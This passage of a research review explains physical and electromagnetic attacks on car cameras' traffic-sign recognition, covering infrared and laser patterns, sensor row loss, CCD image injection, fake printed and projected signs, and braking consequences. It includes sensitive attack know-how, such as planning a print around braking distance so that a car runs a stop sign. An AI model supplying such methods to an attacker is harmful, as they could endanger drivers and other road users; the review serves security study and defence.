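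The "daytime" tests took place at the low end of this range. Sato and colleagues measured an average of 982 lux, and Zimmer and colleagues about 1,000. Both levels are typical of a dark, overcast day, while direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux. Sato and colleagues did not expect their attack to work in strong sunshine without a much more dangerous laser.

Zimmer and colleagues simulated brighter conditions, with these results for German signs:

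| Light on the sign | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any sign read as any wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76% | 95% |
| 2,000 lux | 69% | 94% |
| 3,000 lux | 57% | 89% |
| 4,000 lux | 15% | 68% |

As ambient light increases, the targeted attack fails first. At 4,000 lux, the infrared still causes many errors but rarely produces a particular sign. A stronger lamp would raise these limits, though direct sunlight is 25 times brighter than the level in the last row.

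The attack can also fail in darkness. At night, the spinning display's wedges misled ConvNeXt small about a stop sign in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres, compared with 97% indoors. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues explain that the exposure did not meet the timing condition, so the camera recorded the wedges imprecisely. The full disc still worked in every frame at that distance.

### What counts as a misread sign

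All three studies of traffic signs report success rates of up to 100%, but they count different things.

| Study | What counts as success | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Any wrong sign, or no sign detected | Trials with a stationary camera, or frames from a moving car |
| Zimmer and colleagues | A chosen sign, any wrong sign or no sign detected, depending on the test | Patterns that worked with a stationary camera, or frames from a moving car |
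| Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues | Any wrong answer | Frames in a 30-second video, or frames from a moving car |

A 100% success rate in a stationary test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If ten out of ten patterns work, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. A 30-second video contains hundreds of frames, but they all show the same sign from the same place in the same light, so they can show whether the effect is steady but not whether it would work at another junction.

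The laser study also measured how often the classifier gave the wrong answer that the simulation had predicted, which indicates how much control an attacker has. The table gives the ranges for one automotive camera across the three driving speeds. ARTS and LISA are collections of American sign images used to train the classifiers, and GTSRB is a German one.

| Sign and training data | Any wrong sign, night | Predicted sign, night | Any wrong sign, day | Predicted sign, day |
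|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ARTS | 100% | 100% | 91–100% | 75–88% |
| Stop, GTSRB | 85–99% | 85–91% | 80–88% | 40–57% |
| 25 mph limit, ARTS | 100% | 0% | 100% | 18–58% |
| 25 mph limit, LISA | 99–100% | 0–31% | 100% | 87–98% |

At night, the ARTS classifier misread the speed limit in every frame, but never as the predicted sign. An attacker trying to make cars speed up could instead have made them slow down, or caused a reading that a car would ignore.

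The spinning display gave its operators no more control over which wrong sign the model output. In simulations with smaller displays, ResNet-50 most often misread the 30 km/h sign as a 50 km/h limit. In the physical tests, the most common wrong answer was usually "no vehicles", a German sign with a red ring around an empty white circle, perhaps because a bright disc hid the number. At 20 metres, ResNet-50 misread the sign in 88% of frames when the display showed wedges, most often as the end of all limits, which could be more dangerous. The researchers did not choose that answer in advance.

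Only Zimmer and colleagues have physically produced false signs of their choice with infrared light, and they had access to the classifier's scores. They argue that an attacker could design the pattern on a different classifier, because in simulation 56% to 77% of their patterns also misled classifiers other than the one each was designed for. However, that test counted any wrong sign as a success. They did not report how often a pattern produces the chosen sign on an unknown classifier, which an attacker would need to know before targeting a car whose software they cannot query.

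## How does electrical interference change the colours in the image?

Electromagnetic signal injection uses radio waves to disturb a camera's electronics, which can change the image without shining light into the lens. In the CMOS sensors usual in cars, it mainly removes rows from the raw image, so the processor gives later rows the wrong colours. In CCD sensors, an older type of image chip, it can add a whole picture to the captured image. No known study has used either effect to put a chosen, readable traffic sign into an image.

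### How a row goes missing

A CMOS sensor turns each row of pixels into numbers and sends them to the processor as one packet, over a short cable or metal tracks on a circuit board. These conductors also act as antennas. To limit interference, the camera sends each signal over a pair of conductors, and the receiver reads only the difference between their voltages. Interference that raises both voltages by the same amount cancels out.

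Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) showed in *GlitchHiker* that this protection can fail. They wanted to explain the purple stripes that owners of phones, webcams and hobbyist cameras had reported for nearly a decade. They measured both wires under strong interference and found that the interference affected the wires unequally, so part of it remained in the difference between their signals and corrupted the data.

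The receiver detects such errors with a checksum, a number calculated from the row's contents. If the checksum is wrong, the receiver discards the row and writes the next good row in its place, so all later rows move up by one. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the loss by checking the size of the raw files, which shrank from 384,000 bytes to 380,928 in one case. According to *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), many commercial image sensor products discard and replace rows this way.

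### Why a red sign turns green

A missing row moves the rows after it up by one. This changes the colours because, in a Bayer pattern, rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue ones. The processor doesn't detect the missing row, so it assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow.

Suppose a red sign gives raw values of 200 for red, 30 for green and 30 for blue, and row 2 is lost. The table shows how the processor interprets the rows that arrive.

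| Place in the image | Row that arrives | Its values | Colours the processor assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200, 30, 200, 30 | red, green | red 200, green 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 200, 30, 200, 30 | green, blue | green 200, blue 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | red, green | red 30, green 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 200, 30, 200, 30 | green, blue | green 200, blue 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | red, green | red 30, green 30 |

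From the second place on, every red and blue value is 30, and the green values alternate between 200 in one row and 30 in the next. Demosaicing fills in each missing green value by averaging two neighbours of 200 and two of 30, which gives 115. The pixels that the processor treats as green keep their values of 200 or 30, so the surface has a fine line texture, but its average colour is green (30, 115, 30).

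For any evenly coloured surface, the rule is:

- new red = old green
- new green = (old red + old blue) / 2
- new blue = old green

The table applies this rule to some made-up sign colours.

| Paint | Correct values | Values after a lost row | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 30, 30 | 30, 115, 30 | green |
| Blue | 20, 80, 180 | 80, 100, 80 | greyish green |
| Green | 20, 120, 60 | 120, 40, 120 | purple |
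| Yellow | 240, 190, 20 | 190, 130, 190 | pale purple |
| White | 220, 220, 220 | 220, 220, 220 | white |

Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they photographed a colour chart. Red turned green, green turned purple and greys did not change.

White balance comes after the mix-up and can change this result. With the factors from the infrared example (2 for red, 1 for green and 1.6 for blue), a surface that should come out as a grey of (100, 100, 100) has raw values of (50, 100, 62.5). A lost row changes these to (100, 56, 100), and white balance turns them into (200, 56, 160), a strong purplish pink. This explains why the stripes in real pictures are mostly purple. With the same factors, a sign that should come out as (200, 30, 30) would become a dark grey of about (60, 59, 48) instead of green.

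If a second row is lost further down, the colour order is correct again below it, which leaves a coloured strip across the full width of the image between the two lost rows. Losing two neighbouring rows causes no strip, because the second loss immediately corrects the first.

The strip changes a sign's colours much more than its shapes. The number on a speed limit sign stays dark against a lighter background and moves up by only a row or so. Row loss therefore can't turn a 30 into an 80, though it may stop the recogniser from finding the sign or lower its confidence. Row loss could be more dangerous at a traffic light, where it may make a red lamp look green.

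Losing many rows removes part of the scene. The 75-centimetre sign from the earlier examples covers 75 rows at 20 metres. To delete it completely, an attacker would have to destroy all 75 rows, which would also delete everything beside the sign. The bottom of the finished image would then contain 75 rows from an earlier frame.

### What the 2023 experiments showed

Jiang and colleagues produced strips in all eight CMOS cameras they tested, including two dashboard cameras and a phone. They could choose the position, width and number of strips by timing the interference to match the camera's frames. The timing must be precise, because if a sensor sends a row every 20 microseconds, an error of one millisecond moves the strip by 50 rows, two thirds of the height of the sign in the example.

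To test the effect on software, the researchers showed 100 driving scenes on a monitor and filmed them with three of the cameras. Across four object detectors, a single strip made at least one object disappear, appear or change its label in 82.7% to 98.5% of attacks, depending on the detector. On average, objects disappeared in 77.2% of attacks, false ones appeared in 60.0%, and labels changed in 27.8%.

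These rates are high partly because street scenes contain many objects. If a picture has 15 objects and a strip has a 10% chance of affecting each one, the attack counts as a success 79% of the time. The rates therefore do not give the chance of affecting a particular sign.

The researchers also tried to cause specific errors. They simulated strips on pictures of the target, searched for positions and widths that would produce the error they wanted, and then recreated those strips with real interference. In one example, the detector labelled a discoloured traffic light "stop sign". This is the closest the study came to producing a chosen sign, although the image contained no red octagon and no word "STOP".

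Jiang and colleagues said this worked in an ideal set-up. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would need to see the camera's current image, calculate the strips in real time and get their timing exactly right. Small colour differences caused by changes in the camera's exposure could also alter the detector's result.

### Colour strips in driving scenes

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated the strips on 10,000 photographs from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, because real interference is slow to test. Their program starts with a finished colour image instead of a raw one. Within each strip, it picks out one colour value per pixel in a Bayer arrangement, replaces each value with the one from the row below, and demosaics the result. This reproduces the colour mix-up in the table above. However, the camera has already balanced the colours in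 these photographs, so a grey road should stay grey in the simulation, while a real attack would often turn it purple.

Liao and colleagues randomly divided the photographs into four groups with 0, 1 to 6, 7 to 12 or 13 to 20 strips. They tested three neural networks, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, each of which detects vehicles and marks the area where the car can drive.

The score for vehicles is mAP50, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses vehicles or reports false ones. A detection counts as correct only if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. The score for the drivable area is the overlap between the network's predicted area and the true area, divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the average loss across the three networks, as a percentage of the score without strips.

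| Task and scene | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, motorway | 22% | 53% | 71% |
| Vehicles, residential street | 12% | 38% | 61% |
| Vehicles, city street | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Drivable area, motorway | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| Drivable area, city street | 2% | 7% | 13% |

The networks lost much more accuracy on vehicles than on the drivable area. Even so, in some pictures they marked the oncoming lane as drivable or missed much of the car's own lane. Time of day made little difference. With 13 to 20 strips, the vehicle score fell by 64% at night and 63% in daytime.

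None of this measures traffic-sign recognition. The three networks detect only cars, buses, trucks and trains, and combine them into a single "vehicle" class.

Liao and colleagues checked their simulation against 300 pictures with real interference. An earlier project had made these by showing 100 everyday photographs on a screen and capturing each with a camera at three levels of interference. For each picture, Liao's team simulated the same number of strips in the same places. They then ran a range of object detectors on both sets and found no statistically significant difference in how much accuracy the detectors lost.

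This supports using the simulation to estimate average losses, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of picture are equivalent, because a small test can miss a real difference. The test didn't use driving scenes or the three driving networks, nor did it measure how often an attacker could cause 20 strips in a moving car.

A simulation by Zhang instead removes rows from the raw image, so it includes the upward shift. In a comparison on four CMOS sensors, its images closely matched those with real interference, but only after the program had identified the missing rows from the real images. It cannot predict from the strength of the interference which rows will be lost.

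Zhang also tested networks that label whole pictures, a task closer to reading a sign. With 1 to 20 randomly placed strips, three of them lost 16% to 31% of their accuracy, while three object detectors lost 19% to 51% of their mAP50. This suggests that strips may hinder finding a sign more than reading it, although these tests did not use road signs.

### Pictures injected into CCD cameras

In a CCD sensor, the pixels pass their electric charges along the chip to an output, which converts them to voltages one after another. Each voltage travels through a long analogue circuit before the camera turns it into a number. Interference in this circuit raises or lowers the voltage passing through at that moment. An attacker can brighten or darken chosen pixels, and so draw a picture, by changing the strength of the interference over time.

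*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) demonstrated control over brightness down to single pixels. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to colour pictures in normal light. The method relies on aliasing, which occurs because the camera samples the interfering wave only once per pixel. If the wave completes a whole number of cycles between samples, every pixel changes by the same amount and the whole picture becomes brighter or darker. If it completes an extra half cycle, neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions.

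In a Bayer pattern, neighbouring pixels in a row measure different colours. Opposite changes therefore raise red and lower green in one kind of row, and raise blue and lower green in the other. Shifting the wave's timing by half a cycle reverses the direction. Suppose the background is a grey of (100, 100, 100) and the interference changes each pixel by 60. Averaging the green values from both kinds of row gives four possible colours:

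| Rows with red and green | Rows with green and blue | Average colour |
|---|---|---|
| red up, green down | green up, blue down | 160, 100, 40 (orange) |
| red down, green up | green down, blue up | 40, 100, 160 (blue) |
| red up, green down | green down, blue up | 160, 40, 160 (purple) |
| red down, green up | green up, blue down | 40, 160, 40 (green) |

The attacker can produce the colours in between by using different strengths of interference in the two kinds of row. If red changes by a and blue by b, green changes by −(a + b)/2. The attacker can therefore set only two of the three changes independently, so they can choose any hue but can't choose its brightness and saturation separately.

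Ren and colleagues produced every hue in all 15 CCD cameras they tested. The cameras with analogue output were easier to influence, with brightness changes of up to 156 levels out of 255. The least affected digital camera changed by at most 41 levels. They also injected text, a company logo and QR codes, which more than ten scanning systems read correctly. Finally, they injected images of cars and people into 60 dark scenes. Three object detectors found the false cars in 96.7% to 100% of the scenes and the false people in all of them.

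The paper does not report injecting a traffic sign. Its method can draw legible text and a working QR code, so it could probably draw a speed limit sign too, but only in a CCD camera under similar conditions.

### Why this need not work on a car's camera

CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced CCDs in autonomous vehicles, according to the 2021 CCD study, and they read out their pixels differently. Most CMOS sensors convert the pixel voltages to digital data on the chip, so the voltages travel only a short distance. They convert a whole row at once, with a separate converter for each column, so interference at any one moment affects many pixels together. After conversion, an error makes the checksum wrong and the row disappears, rather than making a pixel slightly redder.

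Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras. The 2021 study also tested two CMOS sensors to support its explanation that the CCD's design makes the attack possible.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, also produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands in a CMOS camera's images without losing any rows. They suspect that the interference reached the pixel signals before conversion, but have not established the cause. They could make the bands wider or narrower but did not draw shapes.

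In a test with 93 street scenes shown on a screen, four YOLO detectors found 71–77% of the objects without the bands and 51–61% with them. Two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, lost only about one and four percentage points, respectively. The objects included traffic lights but no signs. The researchers tested one type of sensor, with the antenna about five centimetres from the sensor's cable.

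*CamPI*, a 2026 paper, describes another way to create stripes in the image, by injecting signals into the camera's power supply. The attack uses a simulation to design stripes that mislead recognition software. Stripes are more useful to an attacker than random noise, but they are still far from a picture of a sign.

### Compared with attacks that use light

Electrical attacks have worked only when the equipment was very close to the camera. The table compares them with two light-based attacks on signs, GhostStripe and the infrared pattern of Zimmer and colleagues.

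| Attack | Distance in the tests | Where the equipment is | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row loss in CMOS cameras | 1.5 to 8 cm, or just over 30 cm with a directional antenna | On or beside the camera | Position, width and number of strips across the whole image |
| Injection into CCD cameras | Usually 7 cm, at most 1 m | Beside the camera | Shapes, text and hue |
| GhostStripe | 10 to 32 m from camera to sign | Near the sign, plus a sensor in the car for a chosen result | Coloured stripes on the sign |
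| Infrared pattern | Up to 30 m from camera to sign | Near the sign | Lit and unlit squares on the sign |

The distances in the table measure different things. A light-based attack uses the camera's view of a distant sign, whereas radio interference has to reach the camera's wiring. Ren and colleagues found that the power this interference requires grows with the square of the distance, so an attack that works at one metre needs 100 times the power at ten metres. An attacker at the roadside would therefore find it very hard to affect a passing car.

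A device attached to the camera avoids this problem because it travels with the car. Jiang and colleagues fixed a battery-powered prototype less than 15 centimetres long to the back of a dashboard camera. A detector processing the camera's pictures missed cars, reported a person and a train that were not there, and mistook one car for a boat. The researchers suggest that someone could attach such a device during a car wash or a repair. GhostStripe2 also needs equipment installed in the car, but its lamp affects only the sign it shines on, while a device at the camera could in principle interfere anywhere along the route.

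Most of the other experiments used laboratory signal generators and amplifiers. Radio waves don't need a clear line of sight, and their effect doesn't depend on daylight, which defeats many light-based attacks. Shielding can weaken the effect, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that cameras can pass standard interference tests and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

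As with infrared light, a person at the roadside sees nothing unusual on the sign, but the strips are obvious in the camera's image because they run across the road and sky as well as the sign. A picture injected into a CCD camera can be harder to notice. When Ren and colleagues asked 40 people to tell real images from altered ones, the participants were right 58% of the time, both for traffic scenes and on average.

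Radio interference alone can recolour or disrupt the image a CMOS camera records, but attackers have not yet been able to use it to add a new sign to the image. An attacker with access to the car's internal network could send the software an entire false image, but that is a computer intrusion rather than a physical attack on the camera.

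## Do such attacks affect cars on sale and the way they drive?

Researchers have used printed and projected images, which people at the roadside can also see, to make cars on sale miss real traffic signs and report false ones. There is much less evidence that attacks on the camera itself affect these cars, because GhostStripe and the infrared studies of traffic signs all used recognisers that the researchers had chosen or trained. A successful attack changes only what the software reads. How the car responds depends on how far away the sign is, how long the false reading lasts and whether the driving software uses signs at all.

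### Printed patterns on four production cars

Wang and colleagues ran the first large-scale test on production cars, in the same study that counted the brands using traffic-sign recognition. They took four cars from 2023 and 2024 and tried to hide real signs from them with printed patterns from earlier research. The recogniser missed the real sign in two of the 30 combinations they tried, a success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

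The average is low because 28 of the 30 combinations failed, but the other two worked reliably. The same print may therefore be a serious problem for one car model and harmless to another.

One likely reason for the gap is that attackers design a print using a recogniser they can examine, and the print often fails on others. Ma and colleagues measured this in simulation with an older printed pattern that imitates a stop sign. In 98.6% of cases, the pattern fooled the detector its designers had used, but it fooled seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4% of cases. This pattern creates a false sign instead of hiding a real one, but both kinds of attack can fail on a recogniser the attackers couldn't examine.

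These rates do not predict how well attacks on the sensor would work. A printed pattern acts on the recogniser, whereas an infrared attack depends first on whether the camera has a filter that blocks infrared, and a flickering-light attack depends on the exposure time. Wang and colleagues tested neither kind of sensor attack, so their success rates on the same four cars could be higher or lower.

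### Sign memory makes hiding harder and faking easier

Three of the four cars had the sign memory described earlier. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work every time the car could read the sign, but an attack that plants a false one needs to work only once. This applies to any attack, because the memory comes after the camera and the recogniser.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop-sign attacks outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres, one print reduced a detector's success at finding the sign from 80.1% of frames to 38.2%, so the detector missed it in 61.8%. At 30 miles an hour (48 km/h), a car crosses those five metres in 0.37 seconds, or about 11 frames at 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of the detector missing the sign in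 all 11 would be 0.618¹¹, or about 0.5%.

By the same arithmetic, sign memory helps an attacker who displays a false sign. Ma and colleagues printed a poster that a detector read as a stop sign in only 47.8% of frames at night. With five independent chances, a car with sign memory would accept it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.522⁵, or about 96%. Both calculations are approximate, because neighbouring frames look alike and some systems may wait for several matching frames.

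UC Irvine (2025) quoted the production-car study's lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that sign memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The university also said that stickers can make nonexistent signs appear to some vehicles. But the tests on the four cars covered only hiding signs, and the conclusion about faking them came from modelling.

Ma and colleagues later tested false signs on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past a printed poster ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to one side. The poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign for one car and a "children crossing" sign for the other. After each pass, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over into the next. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

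This test is the best evidence that a production car will accept a false sign, and its results agree with the modelling. However, an observer in the back seat judged success by looking at the display, so the test doesn't show how either car would have driven in response.

### Projected signs and a commercial warning system

Tests with projected signs began earlier. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) describes tests on the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that shows warnings on a small display and does not control the car. The *bAdvertisement* tests later used the same camera. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper, reports the same experiments as *MobilBye*.

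The researchers fitted the unit to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a screen showing a projected speed limit sign. The unit accepted the sign from distances of roughly 5 to 16 metres, depending on the sign's size. The attack worked at every hour they tried, but best in the evening and at night, when there was less daylight to wash out the projection.

The attack worked with a projection lasting 100 milliseconds, during which the car moved 0.7 metres. Shorter projections failed, which Nassi and colleagues attributed to the camera's frame rate.

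The unit rejected speed limits inside seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star, but it was more tolerant of wrong numbers. When the researchers projected 21 speed limits in the correct outline, most of them not real limits, it ignored 15. It read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, and it read the sign showing 5 correctly. This unit might therefore still read a valid limit if an attack on the sensor produced a slightly wrong digit, but an attack that broke up the circle around the number would probably fail.

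In a final test on a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, a projector on a drone made the unit display 90 km/h. A driver who trusted the display could have sped up, but the unit could not accelerate the car. The test shows that a commercial recogniser can accept a fake sign, but the projected sign was in plain view, so the result doesn't extend to signs that exist only in the camera's image.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed changes to real speed limit signs that consistently misled a car's commercial sign reader in real driving. The researchers designed the changes without access to the reader's internals. This result is compatible with the 28 failures in the later study, because the two studies used different prints and different cars.

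### How long must a false sign last?

Tests with briefly flashed images give some idea of how many frames a commercial system needs to respond to an image. A Wired article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* says that images shown for 0.42 seconds fooled a Tesla and images shown for 0.125 seconds fooled a Mobileye unit. *bAdvertisement* reports that, in this research, a stop sign flashed within a digital advertisement made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road.

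The table converts these durations into frames, assuming 30 frames a second, and into the distance a car covers at 50 km/h.

| System and source | Duration | Frames | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO, Nassi and colleagues | 0.1 s | 3 | 1.4 m |
| Mobileye unit, Wired summary | 0.125 s | 4 | 1.7 m |
| Tesla, Wired summary | 0.42 s | 13 | 5.8 m |

These results are for older systems, and current software may need more or fewer frames, but the results are still useful for judging attacks on the camera. The simple striped figure calculated for the colour filter array stayed readable over about 0.6 metres, less than half the shortest distance in the table. GhostStripe produced wrong readings over most of a 22-metre approach, though at much lower speeds.

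Hiding a sign takes longer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that tracking software tolerates occasional missed detections, so an attack that hides an object must keep working over consecutive frames.

### High error rates that never reached the brakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign in many frames would make a car drive past it. They fed the detection rates from their outdoor videos into a simulated car with object tracking, a route planner and brake control. For example, if a print hid the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulation dropped 60% of detections there at random. They ran ten drives for each attack at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

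The five combinations of print and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective one hid it in 71.2%. None of them made the car run the stop sign in any drive.

The prints worked at distances that did not affect whether the car could stop in time. The simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors found it in 90.4% of frames despite the print, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car reached the last point at which it could brake in time.

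The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sizes at which a camera sees a sign during an approach. This raised the share of drives in which the car ran the sign by around 70 percentage points. The failure of earlier attacks at the system level is therefore poor evidence that cars are safe, since an attacker who knows about braking can plan for it. These were still printed attacks tested in simulation, with a general tracker rather than a manufacturer's.

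Distance also matters for false signs, because one that appears late leaves the planner too little time to act on it. Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign and three older versions in a simulated driving system. The simulated car stopped for theirs in all ten drives and for the older ones in none. In a separate outdoor comparison, theirs worked from as far as 30 metres, while one older pattern became effective only at about 15.

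### A delayed stop at 85 km/h

Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied what happens if an attack only delays the detection of a real stop sign. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, and altered the sign's printed surface, while the camera and its electronics worked normally.

The simulated car drove at 85 km/h until it detected the sign with enough confidence, then braked with constant force. It stopped 4.3 metres before the unaltered sign, but 10.3 metres past the altered one.

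If the braking force was the same in both drives, the car started braking 14.6 metres later. At 85 km/h that is a delay of 0.62 seconds, or about 19 frames. An attack doesn't have to hide a sign completely if the car is travelling fast enough.

At 50 km/h, the same delay would probably have done no harm. A car braking at the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, about 9.8 metres per second squared (m/s²), needs at least 28.4 metres to stop from 85 km/h. The simulated car must therefore have detected the altered sign at least 18 metres before reaching it. From 50 km/h, the same braking takes 9.8 metres, so the car would have stopped in time. This also holds if the car's brakes were weaker, because it must then have detected the sign earlier in the original drive.

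Romano Martinez and colleagues report one stopping position for each condition, and their car used a much simpler braking rule than a production system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such simplified set-ups. Baidu's Apollo platform switches between algorithms depending on the traffic situation and smooths out small errors, so the same false input can affect it differently.

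### Does the driving software use the sign?

A car that reads a sign correctly may still fail to follow it. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested research planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose a car's path and speed, on 34 types of sign in 5,800 simulated scenes. The planners received a description of the road and surrounding traffic instead of camera images.

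With no attack, eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in 2.9% to 9.0% of the tests. These planners had no explicit information about traffic rules. When the researchers gave one planner the signs as input and trained it on drives in which the car obeyed them, its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

The scenes were deliberately difficult, and in some the shortest route to the destination broke the rule on the sign. The low scores therefore don't mean that these planners would break the law on nine drives out of ten, and they are weak evidence about cars on sale. But a planner that ignores signs also ignores false ones, so misread signs will have more influence on how cars drive as cars get better at obeying signs.

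The low scores also make attack tests harder to interpret. If a simulated car often runs stop signs without any attack, a high violation rate under attack is weak evidence that the attack caused the violations. Wang, Luo and colleagues checked for this by running the same drives with an unaltered sign, and their car stopped every time.

### What maps, other sensors and drivers can correct

In their review, Zhang, Luo and colleagues class a misread sign as an indirect error. A false obstacle straight ahead gives the car an immediate reason to brake, but a misread sign causes harm only in some situations. Missing a stop sign at an empty junction only breaks a rule, but missing one in front of crossing traffic can cause a crash. They add that most researchers demonstrate these attacks on stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and that other signs have been studied less.

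Comparing the camera's reading with a map can reveal some errors, such as a reading of 90 km/h on a road with a recorded limit of 30. But the map may not include roadworks or recent changes to the road, so a car that always used the map's limit would miss real temporary limits. Stop signs at established junctions are easier to check because they seldom move.

Other sensors help less with signs than with obstacles. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a vehicle is ahead, but reading a sign depends mainly on the camera, as Romano Martinez and colleagues point out. Lidar could in principle show that no board exists where the camera reports a sign, but it would give no warning if an attack changed only how the camera read a real sign. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the 2025 review, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine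 several sensors.

A driver who is watching can usually see that something is wrong. Ma and colleagues showed 121 people pictures of false and genuine signs. Only 21% thought the researchers' false sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine one. When an attacker shines flickering or infrared light on a real sign, the driver still sees the correct sign. Whether the driver has time to react is less certain.

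### Two scenarios with a stop sign

The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The table uses 3 m/s² for gentle braking and 6 m/s² for hard braking. The hard-braking value matches the braking distance of 15 metres from 30 miles an hour in the simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues. The last column assumes that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react before braking hard.

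| Speed | Gentle braking | Hard braking | Driver's reaction plus hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 6 m | 18 m |
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 16 m | 37 m |
| 80 km/h | 82 m | 41 m | 74 m |
| 100 km/h | 129 m | 64 m | 106 m |

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h and could normally detect the stop sign from 45 metres away. To prevent the car from stopping at the line, the attack has to hide the sign until the car is less than 16 metres from it. The car covers those 29 metres in 2.1 seconds, or about 63 frames. If the car remembers signs and accepts a sign after one detection, a correct detection in any of those frames defeats the attack.

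If the car first detects the sign at 10 metres and brakes hard, it crosses the line at about 31 km/h and stops 6 metres beyond it, possibly in the path of crossing traffic. If it never detects the sign, it enters the junction at 50 km/h.

The stop sign looks normal to the driver, and an attentive driver could stop in time by reacting at least 37 metres before the line. But a driver who relies on the car may wait for it to slow down. A car that brakes gently would start 32 metres before the line, so the driver has no reason to suspect a fault until then. If the driver notices at exactly that point, the car travels another 21 metres before the brakes act, crosses the line at about 27 km/h and stops 5 metres past it.

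**A false stop sign.** Now suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a road with no junction, and its camera reports a stop sign. How hard it must brake depends on the distance at which it accepts the sign:

| Distance to the false sign | Deceleration needed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 9.6 m/s² |

The car can stop gently from 40 metres away, but stopping from 10 metres would take nearly all the grip of a dry road, and the planner may brake late or disregard the sign.

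The main danger is to the car behind. Suppose it follows one second behind, a gap of 14 metres, and its driver also takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 7 metres. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s², the second hits it at about 33 km/h. A false sign is therefore most dangerous when the car accepts it late and then brakes hard to stop for it.

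If an attack makes a car brake for a stop sign that isn't there, the driver can cancel the braking in many systems by pressing the accelerator, but has to decide within a second or so that there is no reason to stop. In a driverless car, the only check may be a map that shows no stop sign at that point.

### Where the law relies on sign reading

Traffic-sign recognition has its most direct legal role in intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers when they exceed the speed limit. The European Union's General Safety Regulation made this assistance compulsory in all new cars from July 2024. The system may take the limit from road signs, roadside signals, electronic maps or a combination of these.

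The regulation also limits the harm a false reading can do. The driver must be able to exceed the limit the system indicates and to switch the system off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. A false limit of 5 km/h would cause an unwanted warning, resistance in the accelerator pedal or a loss of speed that the driver can override. A false limit of 90 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could be worse, because the driver would get no warning on exceeding 30 km/h.

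The regulation does not cover every other system that a manufacturer connects to the sign reader. The same false reading has more effect on how the car drives if cruise control adopts each new limit or software stops the car at stop signs.

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and the European Union, Japan and other members of the UN vehicle agreement apply it when they approve new types of vehicle. It requires manufacturers to identify cybersecurity risks, reduce them and monitor for attacks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet disturbing a gearbox sensor.

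A lamp that changes a camera's image could reasonably fall under the same heading. But the regulation sets no standard test that uses flickering light, infrared light or fine patterns. The manufacturer assesses the risk and the approval authority reviews the assessment, so two approved cars may have had very different amounts of testing against such attacks.

### Misreadings and attacks on public roads

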